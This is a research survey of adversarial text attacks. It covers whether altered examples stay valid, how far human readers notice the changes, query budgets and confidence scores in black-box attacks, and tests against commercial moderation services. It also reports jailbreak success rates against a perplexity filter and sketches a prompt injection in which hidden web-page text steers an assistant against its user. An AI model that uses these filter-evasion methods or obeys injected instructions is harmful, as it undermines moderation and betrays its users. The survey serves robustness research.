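Since automatic filters are unreliable, another option is to have people check every example. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial GLUE*, built the AdvGLUE benchmark this way, using five tasks from GLUE, a standard set of language-understanding tests. They ran a range of published attacks and filtered the results, keeping an example only if it fooled all three models used to generate the attacks. For word-level attacks, they also discarded examples with more than 15% of their words changed. Five trained crowd workers then labelled each remaining example, which was kept if at least four agreed on a label and it matched the original.

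The paper's summary states that around 90% of the examples from most attacks either changed the meaning or misled the human annotators. The detailed figures don't support this. For word-level attacks on film reviews, the filters removed the following shares:

| Reason for removal | Share of examples |
|---|---|
| Did not fool all three models | 61.5% |
| Too many words changed | 16.0% |
| Too little agreement among annotators | 8.1% |
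| Annotators agreed on a different label | 3.9% |

An example that fools one model but not another may still fully preserve its meaning, so the size of the largest group does not measure validity. A better measure is the share of examples that people rejected out of those they saw. The paper's numbers imply that this share was 53% for film reviews and as high as 71% for MNLI, where the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither.

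Some of those rejections would have happened anyway, because the tasks are hard. The trained workers labelled only 80.4% of unaltered MNLI examples correctly. If their errors were independent, about a quarter of the unaltered examples would fail to get four correct votes out of five. For film reviews, the same rough calculation gives 9%. Both figures are well below the rejection rates for altered texts, so the attacks made many examples ambiguous or wrong.

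The models still did poorly after these examples were discarded. DeBERTa, the best of those tested, averaged 60.9 on AdvGLUE, compared with 92.7 on the original tasks. The benchmark is hard partly by design, since it includes only attacks that worked on several models, along with other difficult examples written by people.

### Estimates from 4% to 99%

Studies disagree enormously about how many successful attacks are invalid. The highest estimate comes from Hauser and colleagues, who put it at 96% to 99% for four attacks. They had people rate single substitutions, shown with a few words of context, on a scale of 1 to 7. They called a substitution valid if its average rating was at least 5 ("somewhat agree" that the meaning is preserved), and an attack valid if all its substitutions were. If q is the share of valid substitutions and p(i) is the share of successful attacks that change i words,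 the share of valid attacks is roughly

Σ p(i) · qⁱ

For TextFooler, q was about 24%, so an attack that changes one word is valid 24% of the time, one that changes two words 6%, and one that changes three words 1%. Across all of TextFooler's successful attacks, about 4% were valid.

At the other extreme, Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *TextShield*, sampled 200 adversarial sentences to check the data for their defence against word-level attacks. They found that the true label was unchanged in 93.0% of TextFooler's examples, 95.0% of PWWS's and 96.4% of the genetic attack's. When Jin and colleagues introduced TextFooler, they also reported that human labels for the original and altered texts agreed 92% of the time on film reviews and 85% on SNLI.

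Much of the gap arises because Shen and colleagues asked whether the altered text kept its label, while Hauser and colleagues asked whether it kept its meaning. TextFooler once changed "some clever bits" in a lukewarm film review to "some clever smithereens". This ruins the phrase, but the review is as lukewarm as before. Likewise, a news story about football is still a sports story with several bad synonyms in it. Hauser and colleagues' formula would reject either text because of one bad word.

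The wording of the question matters even among studies that ask about meaning. Jin and colleagues asked whether the altered sentence was similar, ambiguous or dissimilar to the original, and the average for film reviews was 0.91 on a scale from 0 to 1. Morris and colleagues argue that people will call two sentences similar if they share most of their words, even when the meanings differ, so they highlighted the changes and asked specifically whether these preserved the meaning.

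The studies also used different judges. Jin and colleagues used two university-educated volunteers per task, while Morris and colleagues used ten crowd workers per example. Shen and colleagues describe the evaluation as their own and don't report how many people took part or how often they agreed.

For testing a classifier, the label is the right thing to judge, so the estimate of 96% to 99% is too harsh. But AdvGLUE's annotators also judged labels, with five people per example and a clear rule for agreement. They rejected far more of TextFooler's examples than the 7% that failed Shen and colleagues' check. Of the TextFooler film reviews that reached them, they agreed on a different label for about 21% and failed to agree on any label for another 42%. Shen and colleagues' figures are therefore probably too generous, at least for short texts in which one word can decide the label.

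### Language models as judges of meaning

Because human checks are slow, recent studies often use a large language model to judge whether two texts mean the same thing. Liang and colleagues do this in an attack that rewords exam questions until a chatbot answers them incorrectly. Their judge, GPT-4.1-Mini, accepts a rewording only if each version implies the other, nothing essential is missing or added, and the correct answer is the same. These criteria describe what the test needs much better than a similarity score does.

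In a comparison with two people, the judge accepted every rewording that either person accepted, but it was too lenient. One person rejected 23% of the rewordings it accepted, and the other rejected 32%. Liang and colleagues report almost no errors of meaning in their finished attacks, but the same judge had already filtered those attacks during the search. The low error rate shows that the filter worked as programmed, but it doesn't show how many of the rewordings a person would accept.

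Other comparisons use Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 when two judges agree no more than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. In *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks* (2026), a language model and two people judged 150 examples. The model's kappa was 0.680 with one person and 0.639 with the other. The kappa between the two people was 0.634, so the model agreed with them about as well as they agreed with each other. A better model may not help much if people disagree about what counts as the same meaning.

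*Brittlebench* (2026), which uses a version of kappa that penalises large disagreements more than small ones, reports a similar figure of 0.678 for GPT-4o judging paraphrased prompts. But GPT-4o found only five failures in 2,400 paraphrases, and a judge can do well on such material by approving nearly everything. An attack that searches for the judge's mistakes will produce much harder cases. Language models are probably better filters than the older similarity scores, but an attack can exploit their errors in the same way.

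### Validity when there is a real attacker

All these studies check whether the altered text still means what the original meant, or still deserves the same label. In security work, validity should mean that the text still carries the attacker's message. Morris and colleagues touch on this with the example of illegally shared documents, whose readers don't mind alterations to the file as long as they can read the content.

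An abusive commenter could hide an insult in the middle of a cake recipe. This would greatly change the comment's overall meaning and lower any similarity score, but the target could still read the insult. The misspelling "fo01ish" breaks the rules of grammar and looks odd, but it is still easy to read as "foolish". Wang and colleagues' results suggest that misspellings often preserve meaning better than synonyms do. On film reviews, their annotators rejected about 22% of the examples from TextBugger, which misspells words, compared with 63% of those from TextFooler, which substitutes synonyms.

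An altered text can also pass the usual tests and still be useless to the attacker. If an attack changes one digit of the phone number in a fraudulent message, the message stays almost identical and any annotator would still label it as fraud, but a victim who calls the number will reach the wrong person.

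## Whether the change must go unnoticed

An altered text can look odd and still convey its message. To avoid this oddness, most published attacks limit how many words they change, how much the text differs from the original, or how awkwardly it reads. Chen and colleagues object to this requirement, asking in the title of their 2022 paper why the changes should be imperceptible.

### The case against hiding the change

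Their argument concerns someone who wants to get an offensive message past an automatic filter:

1. The attacker wants the filter to pass the text and the reader to understand it.
2. Neither aim requires hiding the change. The filter has no copy of the original to compare the text with. The reader has no copy either, and can understand "foo lish" while seeing perfectly well that somebody has tampered with it.
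3. A limit on edits, similarity or fluency therefore excludes some texts that would achieve both aims.

If this is right, a study that limits changes to the text can make a filter look safer than it is, because the study leaves out texts that would get past the filter. The insult hidden in a cake recipe, for instance, would exceed almost any such limit.

Chen and colleagues compare two altered versions of a crude joke about a toaster. The version they present as a real-world attack has a space in the middle of the swear word and "peace peace peace" added at the end. The other version comes from PWWS, an attack that replaces words with synonyms from a dictionary, and it changes "toaster" to "wassailer". The first version is obviously strange but keeps the joke, while the second loses it.

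The argument assumes that the attacker only needs to be understood. Many attackers also need to be believed.

### Attacks that need an unsuspecting reader

A fake news story has to persuade people, and a phishing email has to look genuine. For this reason, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023) argue in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* that an altered text is a relevant threat only if it is both valid and natural. In their example, an attack altered a fake news story until a detector passed it, but the altered story contained names that don't exist, such as "Donald Hobo", so it would no longer work as fake news.

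This is a good reply for attacks that rely on deception, but it supports a weaker requirement than imperceptibility. A change is imperceptible if a reader who compares the text with the original cannot find it. Gilmer and colleagues point out that, even for images, whether an observer finds a change depends on how long they have and whether they are motivated to look. The target of a phishing email has no original to compare it with, so the email only has to look genuine, and an email written from scratch can do that.

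The weaker requirement, which Morris and colleagues call non-suspicion, is also easier to meet in part. In *Graded Suspiciousness of Adversarial Texts to Humans*, Tonni, Faustini and Dras (2025) treat suspicion as a matter of degree. They note that earlier studies had asked only whether a text was suspicious.

### What 378 readers noticed

Dyrmishi and colleagues ran the largest of these earlier studies, with 378 adults, about half recruited through the crowdsourcing site Prolific and the rest through university networks and advertisements. They ran nine word-level attacks on classifiers of film and business reviews, using three datasets, and drew the altered texts from 25,283 successful attacks. Of the papers they reviewed that introduced attacks, only six had asked people about both validity and naturalness, and five of those had fewer than ten participants.

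Each participant first saw five altered reviews and five unaltered ones, one at a time in random order. They labelled each review positive or negative, rated how clear it was, and said whether a person had written it or a computer had altered it. Later, they saw four more altered reviews, were told how many words had changed, and tried to pick out the changed words. Finally, they compared those four reviews with the originals.

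| Attack | Given the correct label | Judged computer-altered |
|---|---|---|
| FGA (a faster version of the genetic attack) | 84.2% | 46.5% |
| BAE | 55.4% | 50.6% |
| CLARE | 55.4% | 55.9% |
| IGA | 87.5% | 59.1% |
| TextFooler | 85.9% | 61.5% |
| BERT-Attack | 71.1% | 63.9% |
| Kuleshov | 86.8% | 63.9% |
| PWWS | 74.8% | 65.5% |
| PSO | 63.5% | 68.5% |
| All altered texts | 71.86% | 60.33% |
| Unaltered texts | 88.78% | 21.43% |

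Participants therefore labelled the altered texts less accurately than the originals and suspected them almost three times as often. Across the nine attacks, these two problems were only weakly related. BAE and CLARE, which choose words that fit the context, aroused less suspicion than most attacks, but participants labelled their texts little better than chance. Participants labelled texts from the attack listed as Kuleshov nearly as accurately as unaltered texts, but suspected almost two thirds of them. A study that measures only one of the two problems can therefore miss a serious weakness.

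Participants suspected 86.8% of the altered texts whose meaning they rated "not clear", but only 25.5% of those they rated "very clear", which is close to the figure for unaltered texts. Altering a review seems to attract little extra suspicion if the review stays easy to understand.

Dyrmishi and colleagues conclude from their results that grammar errors do not make a text more suspicious, but the results may show the opposite. Participants suspected 44.6% of the texts in the "yes" column and 73.0% of those in the "no" column. The questionnaire asked whether the text respected the rules of grammar, so if the columns record answers to that question, participants suspected ungrammatical texts much more often.

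Changing more words made texts more suspicious and less clear, but had no measurable effect on whether participants gave the correct label or found the altered words. Limiting the number of changed words may therefore make a text look more natural without making it more valid.

#### How far the result extends

The study shows that people often notice these attacks, but the 60% figure probably overstates how often they would notice them in practice. Participants knew that a program had altered some of the texts, and half of those they saw first were altered. The researchers also spread the altered texts evenly over different perturbation sizes, up to 40% of the words, although the attacks may not produce those sizes equally often. The range of sizes complicates the comparison between attacks, because FGA and IGA never change more than 20% of the words.

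Even with a warning, participants judged only about 69.5% of texts correctly when half were altered, almost the same as the 69.2% that Morris and colleagues had found. If only one review in a hundred were altered, readers with the same error rates would flag about 22 of every hundred reviews, and only about 3% of the flagged reviews would be altered. A company could not run a useful check on that basis, although Dyrmishi and colleagues say that many of these texts "would not pass human quality gates".

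The study also covers only English reviews of at most 50 words, and only attacks that replace words. People may miss more in long or formal texts. In *Breaking the Reviewer* (2025), which studies language models that review academic papers, evaluators knew that a paper contained an attack but had difficulty finding the altered paragraph when the attack used synonyms. The two results do not conflict, because finding one paragraph in a whole paper is harder than judging a short review.

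### Making imperceptibility a goal of the search

Some researchers think that attacks should do more to hide their changes. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Effective and Imperceptible Adversarial Textual Attack via Multi-objectivization*, call imperceptibility essential for practical attackers. They point out that a typical attack searches only for whatever fools the victim model, so it tends to replace too many words and to use poor substitutes. Their attack, HydraText, pursues three objectives together:

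- f₁: fool the victim model;
- f₂ = −|S|, where |S| is the number of replaced words, so that fewer replacements score higher;
- f₃: keep the meaning similar to that of the original.

With score-based access to a BERT classifier of long film reviews, HydraText changed 3.7% of the words and succeeded every time, while TextFooler changed 5.8% and succeeded 99.3% of the time. HydraText needed 1,324 queries per review, about six times TextFooler's 221. Five volunteers rated altered one-sentence reviews from 1 ("machine-generated") to 5 ("human-written"). HydraText averaged 3.59, and two other attacks averaged 3.18 and 2.96. The volunteers' majority label matched the original for 77.8% of HydraText's texts, compared with 66.7% and 63.0% for the other two.

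HydraText therefore produces better examples, which are useful for testing or training a model. The argument that attackers need it is weaker. To show that altered texts threaten security, Liu and colleagues cite spam with extra words inserted and malware with altered bytes. Anyone who opens the email can see the extra words, and the malware only has to run.

Their experiments also count any attack that changes more than 25% of the words as a failure. This is reasonable for the reviews and news stories they tested, but under the same rule, changing one word of a three-word insult would already be too much. BODEGA, a benchmark for misinformation detectors, includes similarity to the original in its score instead of setting a fixed cut-off like this one.

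### Who reads the text

Much of the disagreement disappears once a study specifies who will read the altered text and what the attacker needs from that person.

People who download a pirated book want it and know where it came from. Gilmer and colleagues describe such an audience as colluding with the attacker. The uploader can add borders, change the spelling or insert a page of nonsense, as long as the book remains readable. In this case there is no reason to limit visible changes or to require more fluency than readers will tolerate.

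The target of an insult does not cooperate with the attacker, but the attacker does not need to deceive them either, and making the abuse conspicuous can even help. *What the Eyes See, the LLMs Miss* (Yang, Malloy and colleagues, 2026) tested harmful messages meant to catch a reader's eye. People recognised the harmful content over 86% of the time, while moderation systems, with three attempts allowed per message, detected less than 1%. A test that required imperceptible changes would exclude this attack.

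A phishing email must not make its reader suspicious, so naturalness matters, as Chen and colleagues accept. But suspicion reduces the attacker's profit without preventing the attack, because someone who sends ten thousand emails can make money even if most recipients delete them. A realistic test would count how many recipients believe the message, rather than reject every message that some of them doubt. There would also be no reason to measure similarity to an original, since the sender can write a new email.

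In one kind of prompt injection, an attacker puts an instruction in a web page so that an AI assistant reading the page will act against its user. If the page does not display the instruction to visitors, perhaps no person will ever read it, so it can look like anything. The closest case in Gilmer and colleagues' paper is a voicemail that triggers a voice assistant. They found that the voicemail has to sound innocent only if somebody is listening and the device does not announce what it is about to do. Similarly, an instruction in a public comment may need to look ordinary to other visitors. But if the assistant shows its user each action before taking it, natural wording on the page will not make a strange payment look normal.

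In the first two cases, a platform may also have people check what its filter passes. A subtle change would not help the attacker get past these moderators, because a moderator who reads an insult will remove it for breaking the rules, however it is spelled. The attacker would have to hide the message itself, which may also hide it from the target. Gilmer and colleagues note that a less noticeable attack may still be easier to deny or stay in use for longer before anyone detects it, but they treat these as advantages, not requirements.

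The test by reader does not determine how fluent a phishing email must be or how often moderators look at what a filter passes. Those are empirical questions that cannot be answered by studying film reviews.

### Two opposite meanings of "realistic"

Researchers disagree about which attacks are realistic because they disagree about the reader. In *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues (2022) call a text attack realistic if it satisfies Morris and colleagues' four constraints on meaning, grammar, overlap and suspicion. They therefore classify the synonym attacks TextFooler and PWWS as realistic and DeepWordBug, which misspells words, as unrealistic. As support, they report that a proofreading program filtered out 87.4% of DeepWordBug's successful examples and 7.3% of TextFooler's.

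Chen and colleagues argue the opposite. They say real attackers mostly change characters, which is easy and takes no special knowledge, and rarely use synonym attacks because these need outside resources and many queries. In their human evaluation of toxic comments, on a scale where 2 meant that every altered text kept its message, DeepWordBug scored 1.45 at its milder setting, TextFooler 0.87 and BERT-Attack 0.35.

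For filter evasion, Chen and colleagues have the stronger argument. Dyrmishi and colleagues (2022) also studied malware and network traffic, where "realistic" has a clear meaning. An altered program must still run, and the number of bytes must equal the number of connections multiplied by the bytes per connection. A misspelled sentence breaks no such rule, because anyone can type one. The proofreading test shows that a defender can detect or correct many misspellings, but not that attackers avoid them. The classification of synonym attacks as realistic also looks doubtful, because participants in the 2023 study by three of the same researchers suspected 61.5% of TextFooler's texts.

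#### Training on one kind of attack to resist the other

In their 2022 study, Dyrmishi and colleagues mainly wanted to find out whether training a model on DeepWordBug's examples also protects it against TextFooler. This would save time, because DeepWordBug takes about 0.15 seconds to produce an example and TextFooler takes 0.7 seconds. They trained classifiers for one pass on unaltered text, then for four passes on examples from one of the two attacks, and measured how many new adversarial examples each classifier labelled correctly.

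| Dataset | Attack in the test | Ordinary training | Trained on DeepWordBug | Trained on TextFooler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | TextFooler | 5.5% | 9.3% | 17.7% |
| Film reviews | PWWS | 12.2% | 19.6% | 27.5% |
| Offensive tweets | TextFooler | 11.6% | 19.2% | 43.2% |
| Offensive tweets | PWWS | 18.5% | 28.0% | 45.0% |
| News topics | TextFooler | 16.1% | 17.3% | 26.1% |
| News topics | PWWS | 32.4% | 39.9% | 45.7% |

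Training on misspellings helped in every case, but always less than training on synonym swaps. The largest gap was 24 percentage points, for offensive tweets attacked with TextFooler, and extending the training on misspellings to 20 passes did not close it. The researchers suggest this is because DeepWordBug's misspelled examples formed tight clusters in the classifier's internal representations, while TextFooler's examples covered a wider area. Training on TextFooler helped about as much against PWWS, the other synonym attack.

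These results hold whichever attack is considered realistic. A model trained on misspellings remains weak against synonym swaps, and even the better form of training left most altered texts misclassified. But the study did not test whether training on synonym swaps protects against misspellings, which is what someone running an abuse filter needs to know if they accept Chen and colleagues' account of attackers.

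### Limits based on what a filter can detect

Even if no person needs to be fooled, a limit on the attacker can still make sense when it represents a defence that the attacker has to get past. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues, 2024) proposes such a limit for jailbreaks. Some jailbreaks read like ordinary persuasion and others contain strings of gibberish, which makes their success rates hard to compare directly. The paper therefore tests them all against the same filter, which rejects text containing too many improbable combinations of words.

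The filter uses a very simple language model, which only counts how often one token (a word or part of a word) follows another. The counts come from about a trillion tokens of books, web pages, computer code and other text. If C(v) is the number of times token v appears and C(v, w) the number of times w comes directly after it, the estimated probability of w after v is

P(w | v) = C(v, w) / C(v)

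The researchers add one to the count of every pair so that a pair missing from the data does not get a probability of zero. The filter then examines every stretch of eight tokens, w₁ to w₈, which contains seven neighbouring pairs. Its perplexity is

PPL = [1/P(w₂ | w₁) × 1/P(w₃ | w₂) × … × 1/P(w₈ | w₇)]^(1/7)

Perplexity here is an average of how surprising the seven pairs are. A prompt passes if its perplexity stays below 38,276, a threshold that lets through 99.9% of ordinary text.

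For example, suppose that five of the pairs each have a probability of one in a hundred, and the other two each have a probability of one in a billion. The perplexity is 10,000, and the text passes. If three pairs have a probability of one in a billion and four have a probability of one in a hundred, the perplexity is 100,000, and the filter rejects the text. The limit therefore allows a few rare pairs but not many. Text that makes no sense can also pass, because a series of common pairs can be nonsense.

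Boreiko and colleagues tested five attacks on ten open models, with 300 harmful requests. PRS and GCG search for effective strings of tokens without trying to make them readable, while the other three attacks aim for fluent text. In their original form, PRS and GCG almost never got past the filter. The researchers then adapted all five attacks to it. Average success rates were as follows:

| Attack | Original attack, no filter | Adapted attack, with filter |
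|---|---|---|
| PRS | 89% | 82% |
| GCG | 28% | 24% |
| AutoDAN | 22% | 19% |
| PAIR | 13% | 13% |
| BEAST | 10% | 10% |

Under the same limit, both attacks that ignored readability did better than the three designed for fluency. Testing only the original versions would have suggested that the filter stopped the most dangerous attacks, when it reduced PRS's success by only seven percentage points.

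Boreiko and colleagues can also measure how much ordinary text a stricter limit would reject, which is difficult with a limit based on what people notice. When they set the threshold to reject 5% of ordinary text, PRS's success rate against one version of Llama 2 was about 25%, compared with 63% under the looser threshold.

How often the filter rejects unaltered text also depends on the language. Before any attack, the looser threshold rejected only 0.3% of the harmful requests in English, but 29% of their German translations and 69% of the Finnish ones. A company with many Finnish users could hardly deploy this filter, so a test that includes it would misrepresent what an attacker writing in Finnish has to overcome.

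## What the attacker can see and how often it can ask

TextFooler submits an average of 166 versions of a one-sentence film review to make BERT misclassify it, and it checks the classifier's confidence after each one. Someone trying to post an insult usually can't see confidence scores or make 166 attempts. A service can hide the scores, which makes each attempt less informative, limit the number of attempts, which ends the search sooner, or do both.

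### How confidence scores guide a search

Suppose a filter blocks any comment it rates at least 50% likely to be abusive, and it rates one insult at 95%. One misspelling lowers the rating to 90% and another lowers it to 70%. The filter still blocks both versions, but an attacker who sees the ratings knows to keep the second misspelling and look for another change that brings the rating below 50%. If the filter returned only "reject", the attacker couldn't tell which misspelling had lowered the rating more.

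*TEXTBUGGER* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2018) introduced an attack that uses the victim model's confidence scores at every stage. The attack submits each sentence of a document separately and starts with the one that the model labels most confidently. Within that sentence, it ranks the words by deleting them one at a time, as TextFooler does. It then tries five changes to the most important word, such as inserting a space or replacing a letter with a lookalike, and keeps the one that lowers the model's confidence most.

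Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023) write in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs* that it is unclear whether any security-critical system would return confidence scores. A social media site has no reason to tell users how close their post came to passing. But companies that sell moderation to other businesses may return scores to any customer. In 2018, ParallelDots returned its confidence that a text was abusive, and Google's Perspective returned a toxicity score. An attacker who knows which service a website uses could use that service to search for a text that passes, then post only the finished text on the website. This might still fail if the website sets its own threshold or adds other checks.

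### Searching with decisions alone

Without scores to follow, many decision-based attacks start with a text that already fools the victim model and then repair it. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *SSPAttack*, do this as follows:

1. Replace words with randomly chosen synonyms until the label changes. The result fools the model but may differ greatly from the original.
2. Put the original words back one at a time, for as long as the label stays wrong.
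3. For each word that has to stay changed, look for a substitute closer in meaning to the original that still fools the model.
4. Repeat the repairs and keep the version most similar to the original.

Here, a yes-or-no answer shows whether the text still fools the model after each repair. LBA, from Guo and colleagues, also starts with a randomly altered text. It counts how often changes at each position have flipped the label and uses these counts in place of the missing scores.

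PivotAttack, from Liang and colleagues, instead works outwards from the original text. It looks for a small set of words that keeps the model's prediction the same even when other words change. To test a set, it keeps those words, masks others at random, and measures how often the label stays the same. In the phrase "shaping one great character interaction throughline", keeping "great" alone did not preserve the label reliably enough, but keeping "great" and "character" did. The attack then replaces the words in the set with synonyms.

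Attacks that start with random changes flip the label easily. In the SSPAttack experiments, the random start alone cut BERT's accuracy on one-sentence film reviews from 85.0% to 1.0%. The attack used all its later queries to make the texts more similar to the originals. An attacker who doesn't need to hide the changes could skip much of this work, but may still need to repair some of the text because random synonyms can destroy the message.

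### Scores that mislead the search

A classifier is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 90% of the predictions it makes with 90% confidence are correct. In *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024) found that a badly calibrated classifier can seem robust just because its scores can't guide the attacker's search.

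A classifier gives each label a raw score, l, and converts the raw scores into confidences. Dividing the raw scores by a number T, called the temperature, changes the confidences:

P(c) = exp(l_c / T) / Σ exp(l_i / T)

The label with the highest raw score gets the highest confidence for any positive T, so changing T doesn't change the predictions. Suppose that "positive" has a raw score of 3 and "negative" has 0, and that a synonym lowers the score for "positive" to 2. When T is 1, the confidence in "positive" falls from 95% to 88%, so the attacker can see that the synonym helped. When T is 0.1, the confidence is above 99.9999% before and after the change, so the synonym seems to have had no effect.

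Raina and colleagues tried this on a DeBERTa classifier of one-sentence film reviews, which labelled 89.0% of unaltered reviews correctly at either temperature. Its accuracy under four attacks was as follows:

| Attack | Ordinary scores | Extreme confidence | After recalibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| BAE | 31.4% | 37.7% | 31.4% |
| TextFooler | 17.8% | 54.4% | 17.8% |
| PWWS | 20.4% | 59.3% | 20.5% |
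| DeepWordBug | 20.1% | 65.6% | 21.6% |

They recalibrated the model by choosing the temperature that best fitted its confidences to a set of labelled reviews. When they attacked the recalibrated model and tested the resulting texts on the version with extreme confidence, almost all of that version's apparent robustness disappeared.

Developers can create this illusion by accident. The training method DDi-AT is meant to make models robust, but it also made the classifier almost 100% confident in nearly every prediction. The classifier's accuracy under TextFooler was 56.5%, compared with 22.4% for one trained on misspelled examples. After recalibration, DDi-AT's accuracy fell to 18.4%, below that of the simpler method, so a study that skipped recalibration would have recommended the wrong defence.

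An outside attacker may not be able to recalibrate a model's scores, particularly if the service rounds them. But the attacker could switch to a decision-based attack, which uses only the predicted label, and temperature doesn't change that label. Extreme confidence can therefore block a score-based search without making the model harder to fool.

### What limits the number of attempts

Platforms reveal little about their filters, but some publish their penalties. Debenedetti and colleagues looked at Meta's and Twitter's rules in 2023. Meta restricted an account for a day after seven violations and for 30 days after ten, with stronger measures after that. Twitter allowed 2,400 posts a day but suspended accounts for repeated violations.

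Under rules like these, an attacker can post often only if few of the posts break the rules. A score-based search begins with the forbidden text and submits one rejected version after another until one passes. If every rejection counted as a violation, TextFooler's 166 queries for a one-sentence review would be enough to get about 24 accounts restricted for a day, and its 1,134 queries for a longer review would be enough for about 160. A platform might also notice a long series of nearly identical messages, whether or not it rejected them.

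Hundreds of queries are much more plausible when the attacker has a copy of the model. Anyone who downloads an open moderation model can see its scores and query it without limit, and without risking an account. Text that gets past the copy should also get past a platform that uses the same model in the same way, and may get past one that uses a different model.

Attackers can also get more attempts by buying social media accounts. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how often they will use the result. If a search costs $200, a spammer who sends the message to a million people pays a fiftieth of a cent per recipient. Someone who wants to insult one stranger would pay the full $200, and could more easily rewrite the insult by hand. The spammer's advantage may not last, because a message sent to a million people gives the platform many chances to find it and block further copies.

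### Budgets in recent papers

Recent papers on decision-based attacks set much smaller query budgets than the early attacks needed. In their main comparison, Liang and colleagues gave PivotAttack and seven other attacks 100 queries per text, and in a further test they varied the budget from 50 to 500. PivotAttack's success rates at 100 queries included the following:

| Victim model | Yelp (business reviews) | MR (one-sentence film reviews) | Yahoo (question topics) |
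|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 9.7% | 47.5% | 39.7% |
| Gemma 3, no task training | 39.8% | 62.2% | 88.7% |
| Qwen2.5, no task training | 16.1% | 44.1% | 93.5% |
| Qwen2.5, trained for the task | 3.9% | 32.1% | 46.2% |

Gemma 3 and Qwen2.5 are language models, and the Qwen version has only 1.5 billion parameters. Training it for the task made it considerably harder to attack. The highest success rate in the table is weak evidence that PivotAttack is especially effective, since all eight attacks succeeded at least 82% of the time on Yahoo against the Qwen model without that training.

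Guo and colleagues set three budgets for each dataset, from 50 to 150 queries for one-sentence film reviews and from 400 to 1,000 for long ones. They tested LBA on language models with the smallest budgets, which were 50 queries for one-sentence film reviews and 200 for Yelp:

| Victim model | Success on film reviews | Success on Yelp |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 96.6% | 74.7% |
| LLaMA 2 | 89.6% | 63.1% |
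| GPT-4o | 71.7% | 50.7% |

The model in the last row is a variant of the smaller GPT-4o mini. Three rival attacks had the same success rates as LBA because Guo and colleagues gave all four the same random start. LBA's advantage is the quality of its texts. Against GPT-4o, it changed 19.8% of the words in the film reviews, while its rivals changed about 32% or 33%. Even 19.8% is about four words in a 20-word review. In a separate check, ten volunteers gave the original label to only 70.4% of the film reviews that LBA had altered to fool BERT.

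With 100 queries per text, an older attack called LeapAttack fooled BERT on 37.6% of one-sentence film reviews in the PivotAttack paper and 93.6% in the LBA paper. Different limits on changes to the text probably explain the gap. LeapAttack altered an average of 5.0% of the words in the first experiment and 17.0% in the second. A query budget or success rate therefore means little unless the paper also states which changes it allows.

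Neither budget represents a real service's limits. Guo and colleagues derived theirs from the average number of queries that TextFooler makes on each dataset, so they based the budget for attacks without access to scores on an attack that uses them. Liang and colleagues describe 100 queries as strict, which it is by the standards of earlier research, but they do not present it as any particular platform's limit. Under Meta's 2023 rules, 100 rejected posts would be enough to restrict 14 accounts for a day. The smaller budgets improve comparisons of search methods, but they don't show that an attack would be practical.

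### Charging more for rejected messages

A realistic budget has to distinguish between messages that pass and messages that the filter rejects. Debenedetti and colleagues call the rejected ones flagged queries and propose this measure of cost:

cost = Q(total) × c₀ + Q(flagged) × c(flagged)

Q(total) is the total number of queries, c₀ is the basic cost of each query, Q(flagged) is the number the filter flags, and c(flagged) is the extra cost of each flagged query.

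The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose each query costs the attacker one cent, and each flagged query costs another $2 to cover lost accounts. Attack A starts with the forbidden message, while Attack B starts with a version that already passes and changes it cautiously.

| | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| Total queries | 100 | 400 |
| Flagged queries | 80 | 15 |
| Basic cost | $1 | $4 |
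| Extra cost of flagged queries | $160 | $30 |
| Total cost | $161 | $34 |

Attack A makes a quarter as many queries but costs nearly five times as much. It would be cheaper only if each flagged query added less than about 4.6 cents to the cost.

The distinction matters for recent text attacks. PivotAttack searches for words that keep the original label in place. If that label is "abusive", the filter will reject most of the texts the attack submits while testing a promising set of words. The attack may therefore have more texts rejected even if it makes fewer queries overall. Liang et al. and Guo et al. count all queries equally, so their comparisons cannot show which attack would be penalized least by a platform that punishes violations.

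Debenedetti and colleagues studied this trade-off with images. Imagine 1,000 versions of a picture, changing gradually from one the filter accepts to the one the attacker wants to post. The attacker wants to find the last version that passes. Repeatedly testing the middle of the remaining range takes about ten queries, and the filter flags about half of them on average. Moving forward one version at a time can take hundreds of queries, but the filter flags only one. A compromise is to move in steps of about 32 and then search the last interval one version at a time, which takes at most about 63 queries, with two flagged. Text has no such smooth path between two messages, although restoring words one at a time is somewhat similar.

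With methods like these, they reduced the number of flagged queries by a factor of 1.5 to 7.3. They also attacked a commercial detector of sexual images. The original attack needed 225 queries, 172 of which were flagged, while the cautious version needed 311, with 79 flagged. If each account were allowed seven violations, the original would use up 25 accounts and the cautious version 12. These penalties are hypothetical, because the detector was a paid service that charged the same for every query.

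Avoiding flagged queries can also take too many queries overall. Some of the cautious attacks made 350 to 1,420 times as many queries in total as the originals. Debenedetti and colleagues estimated from the published rules that a flagged query costs 1,000 to 10,000 times as much as an ordinary one, and even at that ratio they doubted that these particular attacks were practical. *Rewriting the Budget* (2025) points out that earlier attacks treat the two costs as equal, while the cautious ones treat a flagged query as infinitely more costly. It proposes image attacks that can adapt to any cost ratio.

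An attack can also fail because the defender notices it, a risk that a price per query doesn't capture. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024) argues that even a few hundred flagged queries are more than enough to alert a defender. Twelve accounts that submit near-copies of one forbidden picture might also attract attention, even if the attacker can easily afford the accounts.

### Tests on live services

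Li and colleagues ran TextBugger against 15 targets in 2018. Ten judged whether a text was positive or negative, and five detected toxic comments. Most were commercial services, including ones from Google, Amazon, Microsoft and IBM, but two were models built with fastText, free software from Facebook. On long film reviews, the attack succeeded 65.7% to 100% of the time, depending on the target, and reached 100% against Amazon and Microsoft. On toxic comments, the range was 58.2% to 82.1%, with 60.1% against Perspective.

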